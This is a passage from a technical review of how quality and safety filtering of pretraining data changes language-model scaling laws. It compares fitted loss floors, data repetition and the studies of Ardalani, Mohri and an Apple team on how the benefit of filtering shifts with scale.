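To isolate the effect of repetition, a researcher could train a standard model on a random subset of the unfiltered corpus that is the same size as the filtered corpus and repeated as many times. Doing this at three or four sizes would show whether the gap in nats shrinks or stays the same.

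### Missing kinds of text

If a filter removes all the text that contains some fact, no amount of training on the rest will teach it, unless the model can infer it from other facts. That suggests a higher floor on any test text where the fact helps. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, write the floor as

$$E \approx H(p_{\text{test}}) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{test}}, p_{\text{train}})$$

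The first term is the entropy of the test text, which measures how unpredictable the text is. The second term is the KL divergence, which is zero when the test and training text come from the same source.

If a filter misses one medical document in twenty, the model still sees medical text but needs about twenty times as many tokens to see as much of it. This is the waste case with a very large share wasted, and the gap on medical text would close slowly as compute grows. Rathi and Radford's filtered models instead fell further behind on medical text with scale, so over the range they tested, the damage was worse than wasting a fixed share of tokens would cause. That is useful for keeping a model ignorant, but the same mechanism could also make it fall further behind on retained text close to the target, such as biology when the target is medicine. On text far from the target, the loss floor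 should hardly move.

The obvious test is to compare fitted loss floors for the standard and filtered models, but these fits are fragile. Ardalani and colleagues fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to 299 pairs of training and test text, with about 40 models for each training set. In 59% of the pairs, the fitted floor was below 0.1 nats, which is impossible for real language. Even when the training and test text matched, the floor fell to zero unless the fit included models of at least 2 billion parameters and runs of at least 5 billion tokens. When the training text was filtered web pages and the test text was mathematics, it fell to zero no matter how many models they included.

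Pulling the floor towards a rough theoretical value reduced the failures to 3.3%. The pull was stronger when the two kinds of text differed more. This method helps describe curves, but it would be a poor way to detect an extra 0.01 nats, because the assumed value partly determines the answer.

Comparing the losses of the two models directly avoids the problem, because measuring the gap doesn't require knowing either floor, but the measurements must be precise. In the example, a researcher would have to distinguish 0.004 nats from 0.010 in models trained with 1,000 units of compute. The noise between Wang and colleagues' repeated runs was about 0.003 nats, and those runs shared nearly all of their training, so a convincing test would need several runs from scratch at each size.

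### Labelled training, unlabelled testing

If a model is trained only on labelled text and tested on unlabelled text, the training and test text differ, which should raise the floor in the formula above. This is an inference, because Ardalani and colleagues compared different corpora and did not test labels.

With a cooldown, the model does learn the unlabelled form, and the amount of unlabelled text grows with the token budget, so any remaining gap should behave more like waste and shrink in nats. Gao and colleagues trained labelled and standard models at four sizes, and scoring all eight on the same unlabelled text would test this prediction without new training.

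The label "good" adds loss on ordinary test text, and the amount depends on the threshold for earning the label, not on the size of the model. A larger model may even follow the label more closely. So scaling up does not remove this part of the penalty, which the developer sets by choosing the threshold.

### What quality filters show about scale

The most detailed scaling measurements come from studies of quality filtering, which trained many models of different sizes on the same filtered data. Safety-filtering studies rarely did this. Quality filters discard repetitive, badly written or uninformative pages to improve the model at ordinary tasks, and they often discard most of the corpus. Safety filters usually remove much less, and what they remove can be well written and informative.

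*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), an Apple study, ranks web pages by their similarity to example questions from benchmarks. The researchers trained 53 models per dataset, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and 1.1 to 152 billion tokens. They compared models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the tokens in Nemotron-CC, a large web corpus. No model trained on the same text more than once.

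Keeping only the top 3% gave the best benchmark scores at $10^{20}$ FLOPs, and keeping 10% was best at around $10^{22}$. By $10^{23}$ the best choice was 30%, although this last figure is a projection, because the largest runs in the grid used about $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs. The fitted share to keep, in percent, is

$$F = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25}$$

so a thousandfold rise in compute multiplies it by 5.6. On a second corpus the exponent was only 0.14, and at $10^{23}$ FLOPs the best share was still 10%.

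The shift was also slower when the researchers fixed the model at 6.6 billion parameters and added only tokens. The exponent fell to 0.13, so a thousandfold increase in tokens multiplies the best share by about 2.5. The best share rose from 3% to 10% but did not reach 30% below $10^{24}$ FLOPs. Larger models therefore seem to get more out of mediocre text than small ones do, and not only because they need more text.

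For these results, the researchers measured benchmark accuracy rather than loss on retained text, because a dataset of easy text gives a low loss whatever its quality. The choice of benchmarks also matters. At 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, a model trained on text selected for ten target benchmarks averaged 66.5 on them, compared with 63.3 for a model trained on unfiltered text, but both models scored 44.2 on 39 other benchmarks.

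### Can a model be large enough to need no filter?

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) considered the more extreme case of unlimited compute. They asked whether any quality filter would then beat using all of Common Crawl, the raw web archive behind most training corpora. They couldn't train on all 240 trillion tokens, so they drew a random pool of 670 million, filtered it, and trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters for as long as the loss kept improving. They measured loss on three outside collections of text.

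| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| At least two common English words | 50.4% |
| Repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these and similar filters) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

The 15-million-parameter model did worse when trained on the unfiltered pool than on the first four filtered sets, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. From 330 million parameters upwards, models did better on the unfiltered pool than on any of the five filtered sets once training ran long enough, and larger models reached that point sooner.

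The result depends on the model running out of new text. The RefinedWeb version of the pool holds only about 87 million tokens, so a billion-parameter model sees them many times. Unfiltered text took longer to overtake RefinedWeb when the pool was larger. With a billion parameters, it did so after roughly one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. With the largest pool, unfiltered text never overtook RefinedWeb for the 80-million-parameter model.

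Mohri and colleagues extrapolate from these crossing points, which include models of up to 7 billion parameters, to the whole archive. They estimate that unfiltered Common Crawl would beat RefinedWeb at about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest pretraining runs. They got nearly the same answer with 600 tokens per parameter as with four passes over the data, but both estimates use the same measurements and extrapolate from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one of 240 trillion.

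In another experiment they added junk to the pool, either strings of random letters or real web pages with the words in random order. Small models got worse, but at 330 million parameters, most of the pools with shuffled pages gave better results than the original pool after about 11 billion training tokens, presumably because even a shuffled page shows which words occur together. A simplified mathematical model gives a possible reason why the harm shrinks with scale. In a linear network with too little capacity for several unrelated tasks, the tasks compete, and the excess error is the part that doesn't fit. Once the capacity is large enough, the excess is exactly zero. On this account, the harm is part of the parameter term of the loss and disappears as the model grows.

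The model trained with shuffled pages was still harmed on the first token of a document, where it lost its advantage because no earlier text shows whether the page is shuffled. The researchers don't expect larger models to change this. Missing labels may cause a similar problem on short prompts, however large the model is.

### Two thousand models on 23 datasets

Ardalani and colleagues ran the broadest of the three studies. They built 23 versions of Common Crawl, 14 filtered and nine rewritten by a language model, and trained over 100 models on each, more than 2,000 in total. The models for the filtered versions had 100 million to 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 million to 40 billion tokens, without repeating data. For each version, they fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to the models' loss on outside texts such as books, legal opinions and Wikipedia.

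The filters changed every constant in the formula, including the exponents, so the gap between a filtered and an unfiltered model need not exactly follow either the waste or the floor case. The curves often crossed, so a dataset with the lowest loss at small scale could fall behind at a larger one. The ranking also depended on whether parameters, tokens or compute was the limit. At a compute budget like that of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the best number of parameters differed by up to a factor of 14 between datasets.

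One filter resembles a safety filter because it removes pages with offensive or inappropriate content. After this filtering, the fitted exponent for parameters rose from 0.26 to 0.44, and the exponent for tokens fell from 0.23 to 0.18. The combined exponent for compute barely changed, from 0.12 to 0.13, and the fitted loss floor dropped from 0.35 to 0.16. At face value, removing offensive pages lowered the loss on ordinary text at large scale, so the penalty was negative and its size grew with scale.

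That reading relies too heavily on the fit. The constants for this filtered dataset imply that a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens would have a loss of about 11 nats, almost as bad as random guessing with the study's vocabulary (11.8). The constants may be averages over several test texts, or they may come from an unstable fit. The directions of change are more trustworthy because they mostly held when the researchers repeated the analysis with the more stable method, but the size of the effect is unknown.

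The same caution applies to their most striking result, that removing exact duplicates cut the corpus to 83% of its size and, according to the fitted curves, reduced the compute needed for a given loss a hundredfold. With an exponent near 0.11, a hundredfold saving requires the reducible loss at the same compute to fall by about 40%, which is a large drop from removing 17% of the text. Still, it is plausible that a filter's effect depends on which text it removes as well as how much.

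### Does this apply to filters that remove little text?

In all three studies, a filter's effect at one scale poorly predicts its effect at another. In two of them, the best filter is looser for larger models, though for different reasons. Mohri and colleagues get this result by exhausting a small pool of data, while the Apple researchers see it without repeating any data. Ardalani and colleagues find that the ranking of filters changes with scale, but in no consistent direction.

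The studies don't establish the scale at which filtering stops helping. The fitted rule for Nemotron-CC calls for keeping 100% of the text at about $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, while the rule for the second corpus does so near $10^{30}$. The second figure happens to match the estimate of Mohri and colleagues, but they compared raw web text with text that had been through a basic clean-up, and the Apple corpora had already been through one. The two extrapolations differ by more than four orders of magnitude even though the corpora are similar, so neither is a reliable forecast.

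Losing volume to a filter that removes 1% to 10% of the text should have a small effect at any scale. If 8% is removed and not replaced, the compute-equivalent penalty from lost volume alone is about 8%, and the gap in nats shrinks with scale. A developer who has ranked the web by quality and uses only the top 30% can replace the removed text with pages ranked just below the cut-off. Those pages are nearly as good, so the volume penalty would be close to zero. It would appear only when the developer already uses almost all the text worth using, which the quality studies suggest happens at larger scales. The volume penalty could therefore grow from nothing to a few percent and then stop growing.

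The small-scale benefit of removing junk carries over less well. Some of the safety filters slightly improved small models' performance on ordinary text, as the Wikipedia experiment of Shilov and colleagues did on general topics. If part of this gain comes from removing text that distracts a small model, it should fade as models grow, and a penalty that was negative at 254 million parameters could become zero or positive. Toxic pages in particular differ from the junk in these experiments, since Longpre and colleagues found them longer and better written than average.

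The quality studies provide the least evidence about missing subjects. A quality filter usually leaves some text on every subject, so its tests rarely depend on knowledge that it removed completely. A biology filter aims to remove that knowledge, and its effect on neighbouring text is most likely to behave like a floor. Even a small floor matters at scale. In the example, 0.01 nats is a smaller penalty than a 10% waste of compute in the smallest model, but making up for it at a million units takes about eight times as much compute. Measuring loss at several sizes on text close to the target would therefore be more informative than another average over general web pages.
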